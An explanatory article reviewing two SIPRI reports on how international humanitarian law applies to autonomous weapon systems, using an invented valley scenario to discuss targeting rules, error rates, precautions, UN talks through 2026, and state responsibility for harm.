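# SIPRI's reports on autonomous weapons: compliance with the law of war and responsibility for violations

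## The two reports and the law they apply

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Governments have been discussing such weapons at the United Nations since 2013. They agree that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to an AWS as to any other weapon, but they agree much less on what it requires of the people who build or use one, or on who is responsible when an AWS hits something it should not have. Two linked reports from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) address those questions.

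SIPRI is an independent institute, founded in 1966, that studies conflict, armaments and disarmament from open sources. Its report *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), published in October 2022, examines how states and individuals would in practice be held responsible for violations of IHL that involve an AWS. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), published five months later, addresses the more basic question of what the law permits, prohibits and requires.

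Marta Bo, the lead author of the 2022 report, had just finished a four-year research project in Geneva on AWS and war crimes. Laura Bruun, who led the 2023 report, had earlier worked for Airwars, a monitoring group in London, where she assessed reports of civilian casualties from American and Russian air strikes. Vincent Boulanin is a political scientist who heads SIPRI's work on new military technology. Netta Goussac is a lawyer who had worked for the Australian government and for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

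The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries paid for the first report, and the British foreign ministry paid for the second. All four governments have also filed papers in the UN talks, so they are parties to the debate that the reports describe. The authors take sole responsibility for the content, but the British funding is relevant to Bruun and colleagues' account of the British position, which is among the more permissive.

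Both reports grew out of an earlier one. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) concluded that respecting IHL requires people to be able to reliably foresee a weapon's effects, administer its operation so that those effects stay within the law, and afterwards trace what it did back to a human being. Roughly speaking, the 2022 report is about tracing and the 2023 report is about foreseeing and administering.

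Boulanin and colleagues also identified a disagreement that underlies most of the others. One view is that IHL is concerned only with effects, so an armed force may use any mix of people and machines as long as the effects it expects and causes are lawful. The other view is that IHL also requires humans to make certain judgements themselves, however good the machine is. They found no general answer in IHL and asked states to say which view they held.

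### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No internationally agreed definition of an AWS exists, so the SIPRI reports use their own, the one given at the start. A background note by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2023), describes these weapons in nearly the same words.

The usual term in the UN talks is "lethal" autonomous weapons systems. Bo and colleagues drop the adjective, as the ICRC and a number of states do, because lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and what happens next rather than on its design. An AWS that wrecks a vehicle or wounds its driver raises the same legal questions as one that kills.

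Whether a weapon counts as an AWS depends on which tasks the machine performs. A drone that flies itself to an area and then waits for an operator to choose a target and fire is not an AWS. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by default is one, even if an officer supervises it and is ready to stop it. The definition includes supervised weapons because they can operate without human input.

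The legal difficulty comes from how the force is triggered. An AWS carries a target profile, a preprogrammed description of what it is to attack that its sensors can match. For example, a commander might send a munition to circle over a valley road for an hour with a profile giving a tank's approximate length, width and engine temperature. Forty minutes later, the sensors detect something that fits, and the munition dives without anyone having selected that object. The commander knew the profile and knew that enemy tanks were using the road, but did not know which vehicle the munition would hit, where or when it would hit, or what else would be nearby.

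An anti-vehicle mine works in roughly the same way, except that weight on a plate triggers it instead of a match with a target profile. Unlike a mine, which stays where a soldier put it, an AWS may search a large area. By contrast, the person who fires an ordinary guided missile usually has a particular tank in view. Bruun and colleagues conclude that people can make parts of the decision to use force much earlier with an AWS than with traditional weapons. They then rely on assumptions about what the scene will look like when the weapon strikes.

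Engineers set some of an autonomous weapon system's parameters when they design it, and planners, commanders and operators set others later. SIPRI's term "user" means the person or group who plans, decides on or carries out military action with such a system. This includes commanders and operators but not engineers, a distinction that matters when assigning blame.

### Four rules on attacks

Most of the legal argument concerns four rules in Additional Protocol I (AP I), a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rules are also customary law, so they bind states that never joined the treaty, including the United States. None of them mentions autonomy. The drafters had artillery and bombers in mind, and the rules are easiest to understand when applied to those weapons.

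The other rules build on distinction, which requires parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and forbids them to target civilians or civilian objects. A gun crew may shell an ammunition truck but not the bakery van behind it, even if the baker supports the enemy. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains protection, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses it for as long as he takes part. A school is a civilian object until a platoon sets up a machine gun in it. Status therefore often depends on what somebody is doing at the time, which a description loaded into a weapon beforehand may not capture.

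The ban on indiscriminate attacks covers several kinds of attack that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. A battery that fires rockets into a town because enemy troops are somewhere inside has not directed its attack at a specific military objective. If the battery aims at a barracks, but with rockets that cannot reliably hit anything smaller than a neighbourhood, the means of attack is indiscriminate. A commander who sets fire to dry farmland to flush out a patrol uses a method whose effects nobody can confine. AP I also forbids an attacker to treat several separate targets in a town as a single target and destroy everything between them. States disagree about how specific a "specific military objective" has to be when a weapon identifies targets only by a profile.

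An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. If a lone sniper is firing from the roof of an apartment block full of families, bombing the whole block would almost certainly fail this test. Dropping the same bomb on an army headquarters with two civilian cleaners inside would probably pass. The treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, so someone has to make the judgement. That judgement is about expectations, so the rule does not prohibit an attack that causes excessive harm nobody should have expected, as Bo and colleagues point out. When a weapon's user may not know where or when it will strike, the lawfulness of the attack depends heavily on what the user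 ought to have expected.

Precautions in attack are the practical steps that make the other three rules workable. For example, those who plan an air strike on an arms depot beside a market must do everything feasible to verify that the building is a depot. They must choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians as far as feasible, perhaps by using a smaller bomb or striking at night when the stalls are empty. They must not launch the attack if they expect excessive civilian harm. If a bus pulls up outside and changes that calculation, they must suspend or cancel the attack. AP I addresses the planning duties to "those who plan or decide upon" an attack, wording that participants in the UN debate often cite as proof that the law places these duties on people. A general obligation to take constant care to spare civilians also applies throughout military operations, not only to individual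 attacks.

Bo and colleagues list further duties meant to make compliance with these four more likely. States must train their forces in IHL and provide them with legal advisers. Article 36 of AP I also requires states that have joined the protocol to carry out a legal review of any new weapon. Bo and colleagues regard all these further duties as customary except the legal review.

### Responsibility before and after the event

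Under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for any breach of IHL attributable to it, whether by a soldier, a commander or another of its agents. Under the law of individual criminal responsibility, a person faces punishment for committing, contributing to, ordering or failing to prevent a war crime. War crimes include only serious violations of IHL.

Bo and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "human responsibility" that diplomats tend to conflate. Prescription covers what the four rules on attacks require a commander to do before and during a strike. Ascription means determining who bears the legal consequences after something has gone wrong. It depends on prescription, because nobody can identify a breach without knowing what the rule required. If lawyers cannot agree how precisely a user must foresee the effects of an AWS, an investigator has no fixed standard for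 judging whether a user foresaw too little.

The report on accountability appeared before the report on the rules it depends on, and unsettled points in those rules repeatedly complicated its analysis. Its first recommendation was that states and experts should work out what IHL requires, of whom and when. The 2023 report is largely an attempt to help with that.

Both reports deliberately limit their scope. The 2022 report does not examine corporate liability or domestic administrative law, though either might matter a good deal to an arms manufacturer. The 2023 report covers no law other than existing IHL and does not discuss ethics in detail.

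### The UN talks up to 2023

Both reports address the diplomats, legal advisers and campaigners involved with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. A coalition of non-governmental organizations wanted a new protocol to ban autonomous weapons, and in 2013 the member states decided to hold informal talks. According to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the states then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all member states.

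The GGE affirmed at its first meeting, in November 2017, that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. Two years later the CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles. Article 36 (2019), an advocacy group named after the treaty article on legal reviews, noted that only one paragraph had been added to the list since 2018.

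The 2022 report starts from two of the principles. Under principle (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons across the weapon's whole life cycle, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Principle (d) calls for accountability in developing, deploying and using new weapons in accordance with international law, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control". Neither principle identifies which human is responsible or explains what a responsible chain looks like when a dozen people have each set one parameter, which helps explain why everyone could agree to them.

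The talks slowed after 2019. The GGE could not agree on the report it was due to present to the CCW's review conference in December 2021, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021). In March 2022 the United Kingdom proposed a document on how existing IHL applies to these weapons, while a group of mostly Latin American states, with the Philippines, Nigeria and others, proposed a roadmap towards a new protocol. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can block either proposal. The talks were in their tenth year by 2023 and still have not produced a binding text. In November 2026 states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

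### How the authors worked

The 2022 report is based on desk research, an online workshop held on 8–10 February 2022, and background interviews conducted between December 2021 and April 2022. The acknowledgements list seventeen workshop experts and seven interviewees, a mix of academics, government lawyers and people from international organizations. Ten of the seventeen workshop experts had already taken part in the discussions behind the 2021 report, as had Bo herself, who was then an outside expert.

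The 2023 report rests on papers that states had submitted to the GGE and on a workshop in Stockholm on 10–11 November 2022. Bruun and colleagues say 27 legal experts attended, while SIPRI's notice of the event gives 30 and the acknowledgements name 25. Only three of those 25 had also been at the February workshop, so the second report draws on a largely new set of opinions.

This is a good way to find out how widely legal opinion varies. Government lawyers will try out arguments in a closed meeting that they would not put in a formal statement, and the submissions show the official positions for comparison. If lawyers from governments with opposed policies accept the same reading of a rule, that is decent evidence that it is not a fringe view. The reading could still be wrong, and the 27 people are not a representative sample of the world's states.

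The method also cannot show what armed forces do. A government's paper for the GGE is evidence of what that government wants others to think the law is, and its commanders may follow a stricter or looser standard. Bo and colleagues in effect concede this limitation when they urge states to share information on how they review weapons and investigate harm. Workshops and legal submissions also cannot show how often a given weapon misidentifies a tractor as a tank.

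The 2023 report acknowledges some weaknesses of its workshop. The size of the room limited the number of participants, some smaller governments could not spare a legal adviser, and the discussion was in English. The report still concludes that the group covered a wide range of views and regions. The missing governments matter because several smaller states are among the strongest supporters of new rules.

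All the workshops and interviews took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. So when Bruun and colleagues write that "most (if not all)" participants agreed on a point, readers can't tell whether any dissenter was an academic or the legal adviser of a major military power. Readers can look up the state submissions, however, and can check the account of the American position against the paper that the United States filed in March 2019.

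## Judging whether an autonomous weapon may lawfully be used

Bruun and colleagues build their 2023 report around three questions, which a commander who wants to use an AWS can also apply as successive checks: how far IHL permits people to rely on the machine, which weapons and uses IHL prohibits, and what it requires of the people involved in the remaining uses. They mostly describe existing opinions and seldom choose between them, so on several points a legal adviser will find a range of defensible answers.

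Extending the earlier valley road example with invented details shows where the differences matter. A commander wants to stop an enemy column with munitions that spend an hour searching the valley for armoured vehicles. In tests, the munitions' target profile missed 5% of armoured vehicles and wrongly matched 5% of civilian vehicles. The valley holds ten armoured vehicles and some civilian traffic.

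### How far people may rely on the machine

States seem to agree that nothing in international humanitarian law forbids people to use autonomous functions to inform, support or carry out parts of a targeting decision. A commander may therefore rely on sensors for some of the recognition. But everyone at SIPRI's Stockholm workshop agreed that an autonomous weapon system can only supplement human decision-making, not replace it. Participants gave four reasons for this limit, some stronger than others.

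One argument rests on the wording of Additional Protocol I, which places the planning duties on people but does not specify how long before the strike they may perform them. The argument from accountability is that a human must answer for the strike because, as one participant put it, "the law does not bite on machines". This also leaves the timing open, since a commander who made all her judgements an hour earlier can still answer for them.

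A number of states and the ICRC argue that judgements about a person's status or about excessive harm depend on values and on interpreting the particular situation, and that nobody can translate them into technical indicators. On this view, people must also make these judgements reasonably close in time to the attack, or they stop being valid. Workshop participants paid particular attention to the duty to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Most, and perhaps all, thought engineers might be able to encode doubt, but only as a fail-safe to back up a human decision.

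The remaining reason is the Martens Clause in Additional Protocol I, which refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Several states and the ICRC read it as an ethical limit on handing targeting decisions to machines. Others disagree, and the workshop's participants did not agree on a reading, so a lawyer advising the commander could not rely on it much.

The American and British reply is mainly that, if the technology and the circumstances allow, people can exercise their judgement well before the weapon strikes, and the law does not necessarily require them to stay in control until then. Supporters of this view add that autonomous functions could improve compliance, for example by showing planners the gaps in their information. Some see no legal obstacle to software that computes elements of military advantage or civilian loss. Several workshop participants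 pointed out that someone would first have to assign numbers to the values involved.

The reply works better for some judgements than for others. A tank will probably still be a military objective in an hour, but whether a strike on it would cause excessive harm depends on who is near it by then. Bruun and colleagues also found disagreement about whether the present limits are legal or merely technical. This matters to anyone drafting a treaty, because better sensors would relax a technical limit but not a legal one.

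### Which weapons and uses the law prohibits

States may not use a weapon anywhere if it is indiscriminate by nature, and a commander may not use an otherwise lawful weapon indiscriminately. Whether a weapon or its use is indiscriminate depends largely on whether the user can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. The commander in the valley never picks out a vehicle, so it is not obvious that she directs the weapon at a specific objective.

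Lawyers have traditionally taken the phrase to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified. Participants agreed that it is narrower than a "goal" or a "mission", but otherwise disagreed about its meaning. Some would accept a class of objectives, so "armoured vehicles in this valley" would be specific enough. The United States takes a similar position. In its 2019 paper, it says that a commander may use an autonomous function to engage specific targets that he did not know of when he activated the weapon. It accepts some uncertainty about when and where force will fall, provided the weapon stays within its profile and a set area.

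Other participants thought the rule against treating several separate targets in a town as one might prohibit an AWS programmed to attack multiple distinct targets in the same mission. That reading seems strained, because the rule concerns bombardment of places with a concentration of civilians, and munitions that dive at individual vehicles do not destroy the houses in between. The underlying worry is still fair, because if a class can be as broad as "vehicles", the word "specific" no longer restricts anything. Bruun and colleagues found no guidance in the standard commentaries on how narrow the class must be.

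Participants agreed more about the kind of target. A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a bridge or a hotel becomes one only through its location, purpose or use. Most participants thought a user could more safely judge objectives by nature in advance, because their status is stable. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (2026) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only during that use. A target profile for such vehicles would also match similar ones full of fleeing civilians.

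Judging whether a person may lawfully be attacked is harder still. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC and several states would ban AWS that target people. Some experts reply that this objection rests on current recognition technology, which may come to match or surpass human ability. Better recognition would help more with the rifle than with the flag, because governments disagree about what the flag means.

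A weapon can also be unlawful to use because nobody can predict what it will do. Workshop participants agreed that IHL prohibits an AWS that is "predictably unpredictable", such as one that attacks everything that moves. They disagreed about systems that keep learning after deployment. At least a few considered these indiscriminate by nature, since users cannot assess a weapon whose parameters change during use. A few others replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable, as long as the capability had passed testing and review beforehand.

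The sceptics have the stronger argument, at least about learning that changes which objects the weapon will strike. Reviewers can test the current version of the weapon, and perhaps the limits within which it may change, but not every version it might become. The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion. It says that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is like firing blind. It has the same concern about complex swarms, which can show emergent behaviour that can be described only by a probability distribution.

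Few weapons are indiscriminate in every setting. Several participants therefore thought that most of the legal limits on autonomous weapon systems (AWS) come from the ban on indiscriminate use. A majority wanted more attention to how people use an AWS, which means assessing the weapon, its user and its surroundings together.

### Why a 5% error rate does not settle the matter

Bo and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a weapon with a 5% failure rate would be indiscriminate. International humanitarian law sets no maximum failure rate, and the valley example shows why a single number would be a poor test.

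Suppose there are 40 civilian vehicles in the valley and the sensors scan every vehicle once. The profile will match about 9.5 of the ten armoured vehicles and about 2 of the civilian ones, so about 17% of the expected 11.5 matches are civilian. With only 2 civilian vehicles in the valley, the expected number of civilian matches falls to 0.1 out of 9.6, or about 1%. If the commander launches three munitions of the same type in each case and each dives at a random match, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle is roughly 44% with 40 civilian vehicles in the valley and 3% with 2.

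The risk of a false match also grows the longer a munition searches. If the sensors scan the same civilian car 20 times in an hour, and each scan has an independent 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is 64%. This is a good reason to limit how long a munition may search, as the ICRC and some workshop participants propose.

A single failure rate also doesn't show what kinds of failure occur. Failing to detect a tank, for example, doesn't endanger civilians. Errors also may not be random. Suppose the target profile always matches one model of tractor, which made up 5% of the civilian vehicles in the test. The error rate is again 5%, but now the commander can find out whether anyone in the valley drives that tractor.

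None of this sets a legal threshold. The ICRC gives an example similar to the busy valley, in which a user activates an AWS against a type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier, although civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. It calls this an indiscriminate attack. A lawyer who accepts that an attack may be directed at a class of targets might reply that the commander is still targeting armoured vehicles, and would then ask whether the expected civilian losses are excessive and whether the commander could have avoided them.

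The quiet valley is harder for both. It is unclear whether, with 0.1 false matches expected, civilian vehicles could "reasonably" be expected to trigger a strike. Even 1% might be too high if the commander has a guided missile that would achieve the same result with less risk, or if she could wait until the two cars have gone.

### What the user has to know

The commander needs the relevant information to make this calculation. Workshop participants thought that an AWS user should know at least six kinds of information, which the table applies to the valley.

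| What the user should know | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| Which people or objects the weapon could strike in its area and period of operation | Armoured vehicles, plus any tractor or lorry that resembles one to the sensors |
| What influences whether and when it strikes | The profile's settings, such as length and engine temperature |
| What in the environment could affect how it works | Dust, rain, or hot ground that masks an engine's heat |
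| How and when the user can interact with it | Whether she can recall a munition, and until what moment |
| Facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful | The traffic on the road and the value of stopping the column |
| The risk of error, malfunction and misidentification | The 5% rates, and which vehicles produced the errors |

Several participants said that users could not be required to have deep technical knowledge of how the weapon was programmed. That is surely right, since few officers could explain the guidance software of an ordinary missile either. But the requirement in the last row is demanding, because a commander who has only the 5% figure knows much less than one who has heard about the tractor, and commanders depend on the engineers and testers to tell them such details.

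States seem to agree that international humanitarian law does not require the user of an autonomous weapon to be absolutely certain of its effects. Some states and participants proposed that the user must be "reasonably certain" or "sufficiently certain" of those effects, or have "sufficient assurance". The United States prefers to speak of a good-faith assessment of the information available at the time. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I is stricter about identifying targets: commanders should seek more information even if they have only slight doubt. Taken literally, this standard would be difficult to meet with a weapon that finds its targets when the commander is no longer watching.

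Lawyers have argued about similar phrases before, for instance over the bombing of cities, where the question is whether the attacker should have foreseen that a damaged power line would later shut down a hospital. Bruun and colleagues point out that with an AWS the uncertainty begins with the strike itself. Some workshop participants did not want a more explicit standard because commanders need flexibility, although one would help investigators. Some experts also warned against using the mental elements of criminal law, such as intent, to define what IHL requires.

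### Precautions, and when an attack begins

The duty to take precautions falls on everyone who plans or decides on the attack. In the valley, that might include the planner who draws the search area, the commander who approves the launch and the operator who activates the munitions. According to the United States, a command carries out its duties through different people, so one officer decides whether a warning is feasible and a particular unit delivers it. Armed forces generally work this way, but each person may assume that somebody else has checked the traffic.

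Participants generally accepted that the duty does not, on its face, apply to the engineers who design an AWS. Some argued that it still affects design, because if users must be able to cancel an attack, a state developing an AWS has to choose designs that let them do so. Others regarded a fail-safe as just one characteristic for a commander to weigh when choosing a weapon. In their view, a munition that nobody can recall may still be lawful in limited circumstances.

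Suppose the commander launches while the valley is quiet, and half an hour later 38 more civilian vehicles drive in to escape fighting elsewhere. While the munitions are in the air, the expected civilian share of matches rises from 1% to 17%. If she should have foreseen the convoy, she had to take it into account before launching. If she could not have, the question is whether a human must be able to call the munitions back.

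A number of states read the duty to cancel or suspend an attack as requiring human involvement and judgement in real time. The ICRC proposes limits on targets, duration, area and scale, together with designs that let a person intervene and deactivate the weapon. Germany disagrees that precautions necessarily require human intervention or physical control at all times. It holds that users need "sufficient assurance" that the weapon, once activated, will act foreseeably and within the law, and that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself if necessary.

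The German position would work for the convoy if engineers had programmed the munitions to abort when traffic passes a set level. It would work less well for events that nobody thought to program for, which a human supervisor is meant to catch. But a supervisor with a poor video link and thirty seconds to decide may also miss them.

Much of this depends on when an "attack" begins, because many of the rules apply to attacks. AP I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which leaves unclear when an attack begins if a weapon is activated and then waits for a target. The earliest plausible moment is when the activated weapon starts comparing sensor data with its target profile, and the latest is when it applies force. Some workshop participants held that every shot is an attack. The United States has said that a single firing may be only part of an attack, and that merely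 activating a weapon may not be an attack.

If each dive begins a new attack, somebody should make a fresh legal assessment at that moment, but nobody does so in the valley. If the whole hour is one attack, the commander may be able to weigh the civilian losses against the destruction of the entire column. The ICRC treats each time the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, but considers all of these attacks to begin when the weapon is activated. It reasons that only humans can make the legal assessment and that activation is their last chance to make it. It also cites the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

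This is the most workable of the readings because it places the duty at a moment when a person can perform it. The duty is still demanding, since that person must consider every strike that could happen anywhere in the area until the munitions stop searching. The ICRC accepts this and concludes that the assessment is possible only under strict limits on targets and surroundings.

### Scenario exercises and the talks since 2023

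On nearly every disputed point, states told SIPRI that the answer depends on context. Bruun and colleagues therefore mainly recommend that states work through concrete scenarios together. The scenarios should vary in target profile, setting and whether the operation is offensive or defensive. States could use them to identify prohibited designs and uses, specify what the law requires of each person involved, and find limits they would accept for ethical or military reasons even if the law does not impose them.

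The proposal is modest but sensible. Two governments that both endorse "context-appropriate human judgement" may discover, when they consider the valley scenario, that one would launch at 17% and the other would not launch at all. They would then know whether they disagree about the law or about the sensors. However, an exercise cannot make them agree, and governments may not want to reveal how much error they tolerate.

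The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a compendium of scenarios in 2026. In June 2025 SIPRI published a comparison of AWS with AI decision-support systems, which help people choose targets. These systems fall outside the definition of an AWS, and the ICRC leaves them out of its paper, but the difference can be small. If software listed the matches in the busy valley and an officer approved each one within seconds, the weapon would no longer be an AWS, but 17% of the list would still be civilian.

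The ICRC's paper, first published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026 with an executive summary, goes well beyond SIPRI's mapping by calling for a treaty that bans unpredictable AWS and AWS that target people. The treaty would allow all other AWS to be used only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians or civilian objects, and under effective human supervision. AWS could therefore not be used in the quiet valley with its two cars. According to the ICRC, armed forces already observe most of these limits with most AWS, typically using them against missiles, radars and warships, but the trend is towards looser use.

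In 2023 the CCW states told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Dutch chair developed these elements from 2024 in a "rolling text", revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held this view. The ICRC (2026) published a working paper on elements for a binding instrument in late August, shortly before the GGE finished.

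The GGE adopted the report of its 2024–2026 sessions on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the final report did not reflect all the progress made, but judged it a good enough basis for starting negotiations.

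The CCW's review conference in November had the chance to do that. ABC News reported that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The conference agreed to keep talking until 2028 but left open whether any eventual rules would be binding. Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW and its consensus rule.

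## Investigating harm and establishing a state's responsibility

Suppose the commander launches while the valley is quiet, and one of the munitions hits a tractor and kills the farmer driving it. The engineers, the testers, the planner who drew the search area, the commander and the operator all influenced the result, but none of them chose the tractor as the target. To hold the commander's state responsible, someone has to find out what happened, show that it breached a rule and connect the breach to the state. Bo and colleagues find difficulties in all three tasks, though few are entirely new.

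### Finding out what happened

The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people of any nationality suspected of grave breaches, the most serious violations, and to prosecute them or hand them over to another state. States must also suppress lesser violations, for example through disciplinary proceedings. A state that ignores an alleged war crime therefore breaches a further obligation. But there are no universal guidelines on how to investigate, and states need not publish their methods, so practice varies widely.

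Some armed forces assess the results of every strike, which might reveal the farmer's death. Soldiers, villagers or a non-governmental organization might also report it. In the United States, officials investigate a report only if they first find it credible. The American armed forces also hold safety investigations after technical mishaps. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States use administrative investigations, which can uncover bad procedures as well as crimes. Outside bodies such as UN commissions of inquiry can also investigate, but they usually depend on the state to hand over its records.

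These mechanisms have weaknesses even with ordinary weapons. Critics say that internal investigators prefer military sources to civilian ones, work from poor or missing recordings and too often conclude that the harm was a regrettable accident. Investigators also tend to treat each incident separately, which would be especially damaging with an AWS. If the target profile always matches one model of tractor, each strike on one will look like an accident until somebody compares the cases.

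Opaque software also makes harm harder to investigate. Engineers train machine-learning systems on examples instead of writing out every rule, so investigators may be able to see what the sensors recorded and how the software classified it, but not why. Bo and colleagues suggest giving investigators the help of technical experts and considering how understandable a weapon is during its legal review.

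On the other hand, a computer can record things that a tired operator would forget, such as the profile's settings and the time of each match. The United States argues that autonomy could make violations easier to investigate, and the United Kingdom has said that automatic recording might improve accountability. Bo and colleagues compare such records to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison works better for a ship's gun than for the munition in the valley, which destroys itself on impact. Its log would survive only if the munition transmitted it before impact, which jamming might prevent. A state could also show the log to its own investigators and withhold it from everyone else.

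The most useful evidence may well date from before the launch. Test reports and the weapon's manual would show what its users knew or could have known about tractors. Bo and colleagues also recommend "decision logs" that record who decided what, when and where. If the testers had noted the problem with the tractor, an investigator could trace how far that note went up the chain of command without understanding the software.

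Bo and colleagues conclude that a weapon whose features prevent an effective investigation would probably conflict with the duty to repress and suppress violations, and that states should not use it. That seems too broad, because an artillery shell records nothing and nobody thinks artillery is unlawful for that reason. But a gunner's aim is at least evidence of what somebody meant to hit. With an AWS, that evidence has to come from the records of the profile and its testing.

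### What makes a state responsible

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Lawyers widely regard the articles as reflecting customary law, though they are not a treaty. A state is responsible when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the breach if it is continuing, promise not to repeat it if circumstances require, and make full reparation for the injury.

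The articles themselves require neither fault nor damage, so whether an investigator has to prove either depends on the rule that the state broke. A party to AP I that acquires the munition without a legal review breaches Article 36 even if nobody ever fires it. The farmer's death alone does not make a state responsible, because damage without a breach is not enough, as Boutin points out in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*.

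Bo and colleagues distinguish the fundamental rules on weapons and attacks from the facilitative duties that support them, such as legal reviews, legal advice, training and the investigation of serious violations. In the farmer's case, the first failure may have been in one of these facilitative duties. The reviewers may never have tested the profile on farm machinery, or the legal adviser may have seen the plan only on the day of the launch, months after engineers had set the profile.

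Such a breach is hard to prove. Many facilitative duties require a state to make every reasonable effort, but not to guarantee a result. States have agreed few standards, if any, for how to review a weapon. It is also unclear which software changes require a new review, which matters most for weapons that keep learning. AP I requires legal advisers to be available "when necessary", without saying how much they must know about sensors. It does not expressly require training on specific weapons, though Bo and colleagues think the duty to take feasible precautions arguably implies it. A state whose review finds a weapon illegal does not have to disclose that finding.

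Even a clear breach of these duties would seldom lead to a claim, because one state's poor training does not by itself injure another. Obligations owed to the international community as a whole are an exception, because any state may invoke them. Zigane argued in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (2026) that the fundamental rules of IHL belong to this class. It is less clear that every facilitative duty does, and few governments would start a dispute over another state's training. In practice, a missing or careless review will probably matter most as evidence that the state took too little care before a harmful strike.

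### Accident or breach

In a 2021 paper for the GGE, the United States argued that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland had said in 2017 that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and resulting harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including through malfunctions and unexpected outcomes.

The Swiss statement refers to "unlawful acts", so somebody must still show that the strike was unlawful. The words "as such" in the American statement allow for an earlier violation, for instance if the commander launched munitions she knew to be faulty. The two governments would therefore probably disagree mainly about a malfunction that occurred although everyone had taken proper care.

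Scholars disagree about that case too. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, holds that a state is always responsible under IHL for its weapons' malfunctions. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, says that a simple mechanical malfunction usually counts as force majeure, an excuse for events beyond a state's control. She adds that an overlooked design failure, however, could make the state responsible under Article 36 of AP I.

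If a false match caused the farmer's death, force majeure would be a weak excuse. Under the Commission's articles, a state cannot plead force majeure if it assumed the risk of the event, and a state that fields a munition with a known 5% rate of false matches has arguably done that. It is also doubtful that a false match is a malfunction, since the munition worked as designed.

Bo and colleagues connect the problem with "normal accident" theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a failure in one part quickly affects others. They add that hacking, software errors and unexpected interactions with the surroundings may make AWS more accident-prone than other weapons. A government could cite the theory to argue that some accidents will happen however careful it is, but it could then hardly claim that it expected none,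 and it would have more reason to limit their effects by shortening searches and choosing emptier areas.

Lawyers also disagree about how to read the rule on distinction in AP I, which says that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Some think only a deliberate attack breaches the rule, while others think a mistaken one does too. Pacholska finds modest support for the first view. In 2005 a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but found no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In a 2017 case about arms exports to Saudi Arabia, the High Court in London also described the rule as a ban on intentional attacks. Pacholska concludes that an attack on civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach distinction.

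A state can rely on that conclusion only if its forces took all feasible precautions. After American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz by mistake in 2015, American investigators examined how the crew and commanders had identified the target. Pacholska cites their report to show that lawyers commonly treat such a failure to take precautions as a breach of the principle of distinction as well. An inadvertent attack may also violate the ban on indiscriminate attacks if the attacker was reckless about whether the target was civilian.

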